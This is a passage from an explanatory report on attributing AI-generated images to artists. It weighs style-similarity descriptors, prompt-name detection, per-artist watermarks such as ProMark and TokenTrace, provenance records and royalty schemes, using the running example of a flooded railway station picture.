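Sometimes a model has memorised a training picture, meaning that people can extract a near-exact copy of all or much of it from the model. Kaptur reports Dai and Gifford's figure of roughly one near-copy per million outputs for commercial models. At that rate, a single user would rarely get one, but a popular service generating ten million pictures a day would produce about ten daily.

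Similarity search is useful for tracing memorised images, because the source looks almost the same as the output. In 2023 Wang and colleagues tried their tuned search on several images that Stable Diffusion was already known to have memorised. The matching training pictures scored high, and everything else scored much lower. The web collection also contained several close versions of each picture.

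Those duplicates create a problem for the removal test. If a training set contains ten copies of a poster and the company removes one, the model can still reproduce the poster from the other nine. The removed file then scores near zero, even though the output is clearly a copy of it. To measure the poster's influence, the company has to treat all ten files as one source. Dai and Gifford note that removing duplicates before training might also make outputs easier to attribute.

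For pictures that aren't near-copies, the evidence is much weaker. In US copyright law, the owner of a work must show that the defendant copied it, because two people can create similar pictures independently. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution that worked would reliably show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

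Courts often infer copying from similarity together with access, a chance for the defendant to copy the work. Dai and Gifford argue, according to Kaptur, that an unattributable output offers a way to refute access. This seems a stretch, because if the illustrator's drawing is in the training set, the company plainly had access to it. A small radius could at most support the narrower claim that this output didn't depend on that drawing. The lawsuits over training also concern the earlier copying.

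Dai told Yavuz it was ironic that, if training on people's work is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Gifford nevertheless thinks companies should adopt the technique and show that their outputs don't derive from any individual's work. A company could generate several versions of a picture, measure each one's radius and release only those below a set limit. But if the training set also contains plenty of drawings by the illustrator's imitators, a picture of the flooded station in her style could pass the filter even though the user had typed her name, because the imitators' drawings would make up for the loss of hers.

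## Recognising an imitated artist from the image alone

Most people who come across the picture of the flooded railway station have nothing but the picture. They can't see the prompt, and the company behind the generator won't show them its training set. The illustrator can still compare the picture with her own drawings, and software can compare it with the work of thousands of artists. People often confuse three claims that they might draw from such a comparison:

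- The picture resembles her work.
- The user named her in the prompt.
- Her work caused the result, because the generator trained on it.

Any of these can be true without the others. A user can describe her palette and line without typing her name, and a name the generator never learned may have no effect on the picture. A picture can also look just like hers even if the generator would have made it without her drawings.

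| Claim | What would settle it | What the picture alone can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resemblance | Comparing it with her works and with those of similar artists | Often a good deal, if her style is distinctive |
| Naming | The prompt | A guess, which is better for short prompts and familiar generators |
| Causation | Training the model again without her work, or a similar test | Very little, unless it nearly copies one of her drawings |

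### Turning a style into numbers

A style descriptor converts a picture into a list of numbers, as the encoders behind similarity search do, but its developers train it to give similar lists to works by the same artist. With general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, the numbers depend heavily on the subject, so a painting of a dog may match other pictures of dogs. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used alternative called Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD).

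The training set contains 511,921 images from the web whose captions mentioned an artist, a medium or a movement. Training adjusts the network so that two images sharing any of these tags get more similar lists of numbers than images that share none. The network must also give similar lists to altered copies of the same picture. These copies are flipped, rotated or resized, but not blurred or recoloured, because that would alter the style.

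The version that most researchers use produces 768 numbers per picture, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. To compare two pictures, the software multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results:

similarity = *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … + *x*₇₆₈*y*₇₆₈

A prototype classifier averages the lists for each artist's known works and compares a new picture with every average. Suppose each list had only two numbers. The station picture is (0.6, 0.8), the illustrator's average is (0.8, 0.6) and another artist's average is (1, 0). The picture's similarities to these averages are 0.96 and 0.6, so the classifier names the illustrator. It also needs a minimum score, or it would name an artist for every picture. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They based these limits on inspecting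 generated images for 96 artists and didn't test them separately.

The researchers tested CSD on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists. For 65% of the works, the other work that CSD rated most similar was by the same artist, compared with about 0.1% for random picks. CSD often confused Claude Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes. The researchers also asked 30 untrained people to choose which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given one, and these participants did worse than all but one of the networks.

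Software identifies artists more reliably from a set of works than from a single image. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, trained a classifier on paintings by 372 artists. It identified the right artist for 73% of single paintings it hadn't seen, and recognised 89% of the artists when it took a majority vote over a set of each artist's works. It recognised only about 20% of the artists from sets of pictures that three generative models made to imitate them. Either the models imitated most artists poorly, or a classifier trained only on real paintings misses some imitations.

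### Guessing the name in the prompt

Some image platforms ban pictures generated from prompts that name an artist, but their moderators rarely see the prompt. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can identify the named artist from the picture alone. They assembled 1.95 million images for 110 artists from four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, the later Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Σ and Midjourney.

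Simple prompts had the form "A picture of [subject] in the style of [artist]". Complex prompts came from real Midjourney users and often asked for other styles and effects. For the three generators they ran themselves, the researchers put different artists' names into the same prompts so a classifier couldn't rely on the subject. They also held out ten artists and some of the prompts from training.

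They compared CSD with several other methods, including a prototype network. This network learns to give a generated picture a list of numbers close to the average for the named artist's real works. It can handle a new artist once somebody supplies her average. The table gives the share of correct names for pictures from Stable Diffusion XL:

| Test | Random guess | CSD | Prototype network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
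| 100 familiar artists, simple prompts | 1% | 66% | 75% |
| 100 familiar artists, complex prompts | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 held-out artists, simple prompts | 10% | 85% | 76% |
| 10 held-out artists, complex prompts | 10% | 44% | 58% |

Su and colleagues report that no method exceeded 91% accuracy, and the best figure in their main single-artist tables is about 85%. Accuracy was higher for the held-out artists only because the software had to choose among ten names instead of a hundred. On Midjourney pictures, with 96 unfamiliar artists to choose from, CSD got 43% right and the prototype network only 17%. A little-known illustrator would probably be unfamiliar to the software too, so these lower figures are a better guide to her chances of being identified.

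To recognise the held-out artists, CSD compared each picture with other generated pictures made in their names, which she might not have. When it had only the artists' real works for comparison, its score fell from 85% to 74%.

Training a classifier on pictures from one generator didn't help it with pictures from others. Adding pictures from a second or third generator improved the results for those generators, but not for one it hadn't been trained on. Anyone who runs such a classifier therefore has to keep collecting pictures from new models, and will always be somewhat behind the newest ones.

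Prompts that named several artists were hardest, because each extra name changed the picture less than the one before. The researchers scored each method on these prompts by how high it ranked the correct artists, with 100 for a perfect ranking. For simple prompts, the prototype network scored 78 with two artists and 62 with three. For complex prompts, it scored 45 and 35. Every other method did much worse on the familiar artists.

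In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from Midjourney users, 74.5% named no artist, 14.7% named one and 10.8% named several, so about two in five of the prompts that named an artist named more than one. The sample comes from an older collection and a single service, and habits may have changed since.

### Detecting whether the prompt named anyone

A platform that bans all artists' names only needs to know whether the user typed one, not which one. Su and colleagues tested this easier task on a set in which half of the prompts named an artist. The best accuracy was about 92% for simple prompts and 71% for complex ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

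On a real platform, most prompts name nobody, so wrong flags add up. Take 1,000 pictures with complex prompts, of which 255 named an artist, as in the Midjourney sample. Suppose the detector is right 71% of the time for both kinds:

pictures correctly flagged = 255 × 0.71 ≈ 181

pictures wrongly flagged = 745 × 0.29 ≈ 216

More than half of the flags would be wrong.

An artist's name in a prompt may also have no visible effect on the picture. When Su and colleagues added artists' names to prompts for two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the pictures barely changed, and most looked like photographs with or without the name. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data, but add that users may still get an artist's style by describing it.

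A search of prompts for artists' names would miss a user who asks for thin ink lines, teal shadows and tall figures with oversized hands, however closely the result imitates a particular illustrator. A style descriptor might still detect the resemblance, but it wouldn't show whether the user had that illustrator in mind.

### Artists with close neighbours

Resemblance is the claim that style descriptors support best, but even here their reliability varies greatly between artists. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked CSD on 1,645 works by 89 artists. For each artist he calculated:

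gap = typical similarity among the artist's own works − highest typical similarity to another artist's works

"Typical" here means the median. If an artist's gap is negative, another artist's works are closer to hers than her own are to one another, so a high score isn't evidence for her in particular. The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. The similarity among works by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan was 0.289, but between his works and Ivan Shishkin's it was 0.319. Adding more artists to the comparison can lower a gap but not raise it, so a database of thousands of illustrators would probably have more such cases.

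Frochte then generated pictures with four models, including FLUX 3 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Each prompt named an artist and described the technique and subject of one of that artist's works. CSD ranked the named artist first for 88 of 95 pictures imitating four artists with large positive gaps, but for 1 of 92 imitating four artists with negative gaps. CSD assigned 19 of the 24 Levitan imitations to Shishkin.

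The generators may not have caused the poor result for the imitations, because CSD also ranked the right artist first for only 2 of 24 genuine works by the second group. Correcting the scores for artists whose works are unusually close together raised the result for the imitations only from 1 to 3. The test covered just eight artists, but the difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance.

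A positive gap doesn't guarantee a sound match either. Frochte repeated the Francisco Goya test with prompts that left out his name and asked only for an etching of the subject. CSD still ranked Goya first for all 18 pictures. His works in the collection were all etchings, and few of the other artists were mainly printmakers, so CSD had matched the technique rather than an imitation of Goya. Naming the artist did make a difference for the portraitist Frans Hals, who came first for 10 of 18 pictures without his name and 16 of 18 with it, so at least some 2026 generators still respond to names.

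CSD's training may explain some of these confusions, because it pulls together works that share a tag, and works by different artists can share tags such as "Impressionism" or "etching". Frochte offers this only as a hypothesis, and the three other encoders he tested also struggled with artists from the same tradition.

### Ghibli features in generated pictures

A similarity score doesn't show an artist which features match. Moayeri and colleagues address this with a second tool that tags each work with terms such as "landscape", "simple colors" and "impressionistic", then looks for combinations found in only one artist's portfolio. A lawyer could show a judge the shared tags and the pictures that have them. This tool is less accurate, however. It recognised 62% of artists from their real works and 13% from imitations.

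In *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (December 2025), Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues applied a similar idea to Studio Ghibli. They used a multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, to describe frames from ten Ghibli films as short statements. Each statement links a picture to a feature through a fixed type of relation, such as colour palette, lighting or mood. Together, the statements form a knowledge graph, a network in which pictures with the same feature connect to the same point.

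The researchers also described pairs of pictures, each consisting of an ordinary image and its Ghibli-style version. They subtracted one description from the other:

features added by the style = features of the Ghibli-style version − features of the original

This left 1,519 features, of which 40, or 2.6%, did not appear in the descriptions of the film frames. Most of the 40 were rewordings of features that did appear there. Each of the ten films accounted for 9% to 11% of the matches.

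Aivalis and colleagues found that the imitations share many describable features with Ghibli's films, but they didn't compare the pictures with another studio's films, so those features may not be specific to Ghibli. Soft light, green hills and a nostalgic mood occur in plenty of animation, and ten films offer many chances to match. We would also expect the even spread if the features were common to most hand-drawn films. The same comparison with films from a different Japanese studio would be a useful check.

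The Ghibli test also doesn't show that the films caused the result, despite the paper's title, because the researchers couldn't retrain the generator without the films. They retrained a small model of their own, using 44,000 fashion images. Removing the images with the most shared features changed its output about as much as removing those picked by a similarity search. But retraining alone can change a picture, and the researchers didn't report a run with randomly removed images for comparison.

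### Multimodal models as judges of style

Many people would upload the station picture to a chatbot and ask whose style it is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested six multimodal models on the narrower question of whether a picture was a real painting by a named artist. They showed each model nearly 40,000 real paintings by 128 artists, plus AI imitations.

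GPT-4.1 mini rejected over 95% of the imitations made with Stable Diffusion, but it also rejected most genuine works. Pixtral-12B tended to accept whatever name the question suggested, so it credited many imitations to the artist. None of the six models accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo. These were mostly small models, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but the results show why a judge must be tested on both genuine works and imitations, since a model that rejects every image would score very well on imitations alone.

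Results from 2026 are mixed. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary et al., 2026) extracted the visual concepts that one such model used to predict a style, and art historians judged most of them relevant. But in *CArtBench* (2026), a test built on works from Beijing's Palace Museum, nine models did little better than chance at telling authentic works from similar-looking ones. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models generally match styles better when they can already name the artwork, which favours famous artists such as Van Gogh over illustrators with few published drawings.

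Grading how well a picture follows a general style, such as Impressionism or pop art, is difficult too. *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to do this after seeing two examples of the style. Its scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.29 for familiar styles and 0.38 for new ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. A much larger model reached 0.33, and CLIP similarity 0.17. The human ratings may partly explain these low correlations, because each picture had only one rater, who had no art training. In a small pilot, two people's ratings agreed so weakly that the agreement could have been chance.

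### What a false match costs

False matches are only a nuisance to an artist searching for imitations of her own work, because she can look through fifty suggested pictures in a few minutes and ignore forty of them. They do more harm when software acts on a match without anyone checking it.

A platform might remove an illustrator's hand-made drawing because it resembles a more famous colleague's, or wrongly accuse a user of putting an artist's name in a prompt. The user may find that hard to disprove, since he could have edited any prompt he shows afterwards. A record made by the generator itself would help him more. The people most at risk work in a popular tradition, where many artists have similar styles.

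Automatic credit could also harm the artists it is meant to help. If a website had used CSD to credit Frochte's pictures, Shishkin would have received most of Levitan's credit, and Goya would have received credit for etchings whose prompts never mentioned him. If credit carried royalties, the mistake would cost the right artist money. Fu and colleagues warn that companies may use multimodal models to caption large collections of paintings, which would spread wrong names across the web. A later generator trained on those captions might then associate a name with the wrong style.

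When CSD can't distinguish between artists, Frochte suggests having people compare the picture with reference works, or naming only the tradition. "Resembles Russian landscape painting of the nineteenth century" would be accurate for most of the Levitan imitations, but it doesn't identify an artist who could receive a commission or a royalty.

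## Recording sources before an image is made

A developer who records sources in advance doesn't have to infer them from the finished picture. One way is to hide a different watermark in each artist's pictures before training, in the hope that an artist's mark reappears in imitations of their work. A simpler way is to save what the user typed, uploaded or switched on.

### A different watermark for each artist

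Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024), in *ProMark*, tried the watermark approach:

- They sort the training pictures into groups, such as one for each artist or style.
- They give each group its own code of 160 bits and turn the code into a faint pattern. To do this, they hide the code in 100 random pictures with an existing watermark encoder and average the changes it makes.
- They add the group's pattern to every picture in the group.
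- They train the generator on the marked pictures, with an extra penalty if a decoder can't read the right code from the model's output.
- When the generator makes a new picture, the decoder reads 160 bits from it, and the software looks for the group with the closest code.

Two formulas sum up the marking and the training:

marked picture = original picture + *m* × pattern

training error = noise error + 2 × code error

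At full strength (*m* = 1), the pattern leaves visible defects, so the researchers mostly used *m* = 0.3. Without the extra penalty, accuracy in one test fell from 100% to 2%.

An illustrator who watermarks her portfolio probably can't rely on the watermark reappearing in the output of a model trained on it. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained new models on watermarked AI-generated images. The existing watermarks they tested didn't reappear in the output of models that, like Stable Diffusion, work on compressed images. The marks were lost either in the compression or as the model learned to remove noise.

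To match a code, ProMark's software counts the bits that agree and picks the group with the highest count. Here is an example with eight bits and two illustrators, Ana and Bo:

| | Code | Bits that agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read from the picture | 10110110 | |
| Ana's group | 10110010 | 7 |
| Bo's group | 01100110 | 5 |

The software names Ana. But it would also name an artist for an unmarked holiday photograph, because it always picks the group with the highest count. Requiring a minimum score would fix this. Random bits match a 160-bit code in about 80 places, and with 23 artists to choose from, a chance match in 120 or more places should occur less than once in a hundred million pictures.

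### Testing the 97% result

The researchers tested ProMark on paintings by 23 artists from the online collection WikiArt, with about 2,100 works each. At the lower strength, it identified the right artist for 97.45% of the paintings it hadn't trained on, compared with 77.58% for a similarity search with CLIP.

The test behind these figures shows that the model preserves an artist's pattern already in a picture, but not that it would add the right pattern to a new picture in that artist's style, such as one of a flooded railway station. The researchers first added the correct artist's pattern to each test painting. They then mixed in a random amount of noise, had the model remove it and read the code from the result. When they added only a little noise, much of the original pattern may have survived.

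Asnani and colleagues tested new pictures, but only of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which are mostly animals and objects. They used a model to generate ten pictures of each class, and the mark matched the requested class 87.30% of the time, compared with 41.01% for CLIP. This is much better evidence, because the model had to produce the mark itself. But the model also received the class label as an input, so the test mainly shows that the mark follows the label.

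Mixed sources are harder to trace. In another experiment, the researchers marked each training picture for its medium on the left half and its subject on the right half. At the lower strength, they recovered both marks from 84.66% of test pictures, again after adding the correct marks beforehand. Two artists' styles can't be assigned to separate halves in this way, because Ana's line and Bo's colours may cover the same area.

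The method works fairly well with many groups. With 65,536 groups of 24 pictures each, it picked the right one 82% of the time. But each group consisted of near-copies of one stock image, and such groups should be easier to tell apart than the portfolios of illustrators who influenced one another.

*ProMark* describes its results as causal, with some justification. The pattern for Ana's group exists only because the developer put it in her pictures, so a clear match shows that the model learned it in training. But the extra penalty also teaches the model which code goes with which look. If Ana and Bo draw alike, the software may name Ana even though the model would have made the same picture without her drawings. The counterfactual test for this would still require retraining the model without them. If the developer files Ana's drawings under the name of a website that reposted them, the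 model will learn the wrong name just as readily.

Marking also reduces image quality somewhat. A standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, rose from 13.28 to 17.63. The researchers called the loss negligible, but a later paper by the same lead author shows bubble-like defects in ProMark's imitations of painters.

### Moving the mark into the prompt

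That later paper is Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues' *CustomMark* (2025). It customises an existing model without altering the training pictures. A generator converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. CustomMark changes the numbers for an artist's name so much that they bear little resemblance to the originals, and also alters the starting noise, so that the finished picture carries that artist's code. The researchers trained it on up to 200 artists. Adding an artist takes about 10% more training steps, whereas adding new groups to ProMark needs further research.

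The drawback of *CustomMark* is that the user has to name the artist. Its supplement says that the method works poorly when a prompt refers to a style indirectly, and that nobody had tested it on prompts combining several artists. DECaDE (2026), a British research centre involved in this work, describes CustomMark as a watermark for training data, but the paper's abstract says that the method modifies prompts.

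Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *TokenTrace*, took the idea further. Their system also changes the numbers for a name and the starting noise, but its decoder takes a question along with the picture. A fact-checker can ask about the station's style and then separately about an object in the scene. The researchers compared the methods on newly generated pictures in 23 WikiArt styles:

| Method | Correct attributions |
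| --- | --- |
| CLIP similarity | 52.60% |
| ProMark | 87.19% |
| CustomMark | 89.25% |
| TokenTrace | 91.67% |

This is a fairer test than the one behind ProMark's 97%, because nobody marked the images beforehand. The order of the last three is less certain. The paper reports results from 100 generated images, and if that is the total, a two-point gap is about two images.

TokenTrace correctly identified 88.62% of concepts when a prompt combined one object and one style, and 81.57% when a prompt contained four ordinary concepts. Its marks hold up reasonably well in altered copies, with 88.20% accuracy after JPEG compression and 83.22% after colour changes. Concepts that barely show in the picture are harder to recover. For example, the system found "sunny" and "hills" only 60% of the time. The researchers didn't test pictures that mix two artists' styles.

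The supplement to *TokenTrace* reports that the system recognised 92.75% of marked pictures and flagged no unmarked ones. It says that a good match gives "cryptographic-like proof" that a concept was used in generation. If the concept is an artist's style, the match shows that her name was in the prompt. A developer could assign a code to an illustrator whose drawings the model was never trained on, and the mark would still appear when someone typed her name. CustomMark and TokenTrace therefore provide roughly the same evidence as a signed copy of the prompt, but the mark can survive a screenshot.

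### Leitch and Chen's influence weight

Leitch and Chen, whose case for crediting artists rests on the finite length of a creative life, also sketch a metadata record for generated images. Their example credits Claude Monet:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Artist | Claude Monet |
| Artwork | *Impression, Sunrise*, 1872 |
| Style elements | Colour palette, loose brushwork, natural light, harbour |
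| Influence weight | 0.85 |
| Consent | Given |
| Restrictions | Users must credit the artist, and may not use the picture commercially or in France |

Most of these fields are useful. A viewer would know from the style elements which features to compare, and a publisher could see the restrictions before printing the picture. The consent field needs more detail, since Monet died in 1926 and the record doesn't name anyone who agreed on his behalf.

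The weight of 0.85 is the weak point, because Leitch and Chen don't say how to calculate it. It could mean that Monet supplied 85% of the influence, that the picture scores 0.85 for similarity to his work, or that removing his paintings from the training set would change the picture by that much. These measures can differ for the same picture. For example, a picture might be very similar to Monet's work yet hardly change if his paintings were removed, because the training set also contains work by thousands of his imitators.

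Probably no one could supply a truthful weight for a large general model. The user knows what she typed but not how the model responded to it. The illustrator can judge the resemblance but has no access to the training data. The developer has the data but would have to retrain the model without the illustrator's drawings to measure their influence, and attribution decay suggests that the result would often be close to zero. The developer would also benefit financially from a low weight if royalties depended on it. An independent auditor would not have that conflict of interest but would still need the model to be retrained.

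Leitch and Chen also suggest storing the percentage of each pixel that comes from each source, so that users could see where one style ends and another begins, and pay royalties for the most expensive ones. This would be even harder, because a model doesn't assemble a picture from pieces of other pictures, and a change in its training can alter the whole composition.

### Recording what the user put in

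Simpler records leave out the weight and state only what the developer knows. The easiest thing to record is the artist's name in the prompt. The C2PA standard can store a prompt as an input to the picture, and docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, the documentation for a software library, defines such an input as something used in a computational process to create or modify the file. The definition requires only that the input was used, so it fits a name even if the name had no visible effect. To check for an effect, a developer can remove the name, generate the picture again from the same noise and compare the two pictures.

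An uploaded reference image gives a more specific record because it points to a particular drawing. Most existing drawings have no credentials, so C2PA lets the tool describe an input that has no manifest. The standard lists style references that predate it as a case where this helps. The description is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. If the user wrongly credits Ana's drawing to Bo, the signed record will contain that error.

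Music researchers have tested whether recorded inputs actually shape the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, built a generator called MixAudio that takes recordings instead of text. For each instrument, one recording guides the sound, and a mix of the existing track can guide the harmony. The researchers replaced the first recording, kept the mix and generated the part again:

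| Similarity in sound to | Before the swap | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new recording | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| The old recording | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Unrelated clips score about 0.66 on this scale, so the part took on the sound of the new recording and lost that of the old one, while the harmony hardly changed. When the researchers swapped the mix instead, the harmony changed to match the new mix and the sound stayed much the same.

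This is strong evidence that MixAudio's inputs do what its records imply, although the researchers mostly work for the company that makes it. An image service could run the same test by replacing Ana's drawing with Bo's and keeping everything else constant, which takes one more generation and no retraining. The test doesn't cover what the model learned earlier, so Kim and colleagues also searched the outputs for copies of training tracks that were missing from the input records, and found few.

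The use of a small add-on model trained on one artist's work is also worth recording. Users load the add-on on top of a general model, much as people used 5you's imitation of Kim Jung Gi. The developer can switch it off and generate the picture again from the same noise to see what it contributed. If the add-on was trained only on the illustrator's drawings, this comparison comes close to a counterfactual test of her influence and takes very little extra computation. It misses only what the general model had already learned from her work.

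The broadest record is a signed list of licensed training works. It proves little about any one picture, but it can establish that the developer had permission, which matters more to some artists than a credit line. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) finds that only a minority of music systems document their sources and licences. Stable Audio 3 is one of them. Its medium and large models were trained on licensed material from AudioSparx and Creative Commons recordings from the website Freesound.

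### EKILA and payment by resemblance

A company can also use a list of training works to work out whom to pay. *EKILA* (Balan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) combines provenance, attribution and payment in one prototype. Each training picture has a signed manifest with its creator's name and cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone can follow the manifests from a new picture, through the generator, to everyone whose work was used to train it.

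The researchers tried this with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They considered it impractical to pay everyone behind a model trained on millions of pictures, so they added a visual search that picks out a few. The software cuts the generated picture into 20 tiles and compares each tile, and the whole picture, with the training set. It ignores matches that score 0.7 or less and divides the credit for each piece like this:

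weight = match score − 0.7

share = weight / sum of all weights

Suppose the dark water in the station picture matches one of Ana's drawings with a score of 0.9 and a stranger's photograph with 0.8. The weights are 0.2 and 0.1, so Ana gets two thirds of the credit for that piece and the photographer one third, even though their scores differ by only 0.1. The software adds up each creator's shares from all 21 pieces and multiplies the total by the royalty that creator has set. Because creators may sell their rights, EKILA can also look up the current owner through an NFT.

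In a test on 40 generated pictures of products, EKILA's top match was correct 83% of the time, compared with 56% for CLIP. But "correct" meant only that paid online workers thought the two pictures looked alike. Balan and colleagues acknowledge assuming that correlation approximates causation well, but the retraining experiments and the research on attribution decay give good reason to doubt this for large models. EKILA's search is also weak on style, and attributed only 43% of the WikiArt imitations correctly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

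*DECORAIT* (2023), a follow-up, kept the visual matching and the payments to creators' wallets, and added a registry where creators can allow or refuse the use of their work for training. The registry may be the more durable idea, because developers can look up a creator's refusal but can only estimate a creator's share of the credit.

### How licensing schemes divide the money

Early commercial schemes for images paid contributors without trying to measure influence. In September 2023, Adobe paid its first bonus to people whose Adobe Stock pictures had helped train Firefly. It based the amount on how many of their pictures it had approved and how often customers had licensed them over the previous year. Getty Images launched a generator the same month and promised its contributors a recurring share of the revenue, partly per file and partly in proportion to their ordinary licensing income.

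A company can count files and sales exactly, and contributors can check the count. But if it pays by these counts, an illustrator with fifty drawings that are often imitated may earn less than a photographer with ten thousand pictures of office workers. Paying per file also rewards people for uploading near-copies.

Music companies are more interested in attribution. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes a formula for paying the owners of recordings:

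payment = fixed licence fee + royalty rate × attribution score

The paper also calculates how much is lost when the score is a poor guide to each creator's contribution. The usual advice from contract theory is to rely less on noisier measures, which would favour a large fixed fee for now. Kim and colleagues conclude that estimates of training influence aren't yet reliable enough to base royalties on, because only retraining can verify them. They would pay for recorded inputs instead and treat payment for training separately.

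An image service could similarly pay every licensed artist a fee for training, plus a royalty whenever a user uploads one of her drawings or loads an add-on based on them. A royalty for each use of her name in a prompt would be easier to abuse, since she could run thousands of such prompts herself if the service were cheap enough.

### Credit lines for the flooded station

Suppose the user typed Ana's name, uploaded her drawing *Low Tide* and loaded an add-on trained on forty of her drawings. The general model underneath was trained on licensed works, some of them hers. Each record would justify a different credit line for the same picture:

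| Record | Credit line | Cost to privacy | Cost to artists | Cost to developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name in the prompt | "The user asked for Ana's style" | Reveals part of the prompt | Ana's name appears on a picture she didn't make | Low: find artists' names in prompts |
| Uploaded drawing | "Made with Ana's *Low Tide* as a style reference" | Reveals what the user uploaded | An unsigned drawing may be credited to the wrong person | Low: save a hash or thumbnail |
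| Add-on | "Made with an add-on trained on 40 drawings by Ana" | Reveals the user's choice of tool | Advertises a tool for imitating Ana | Moderate: the add-on's maker must list the drawings |
| Licensed works | "Made with a model trained on licensed works, including Ana's" | None for the user | The same line appears on every picture from the model | High: obtain and document the licences |
| ProMark watermark | "Carries the mark of Ana's training pictures" | May reveal a style the user didn't mention | May name the wrong one of two similar artists | High: sort, mark and train again |
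| Influence weight | None without a stated method | Depends on the method | A wrong number could misdirect credit and royalties | Very high for a large model |

None of these records would justify the label "by Ana" or "85% Ana". A service could combine the first three in one sentence and add that Ana neither made nor approved the picture.

The privacy risks are manageable if the service saves only the artist's name, not the rest of the prompt. The user should still see the credit before publishing, because even a name can be revealing, for example if the artist is known for erotic or political work.

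Some artists may not want a public credit, given Greg Rutkowski's worry about what searches for his name would bring up. A registry like *DECORAIT*'s could store each artist's preference, so that a service could display the name, keep it only in the signed metadata or leave it out.
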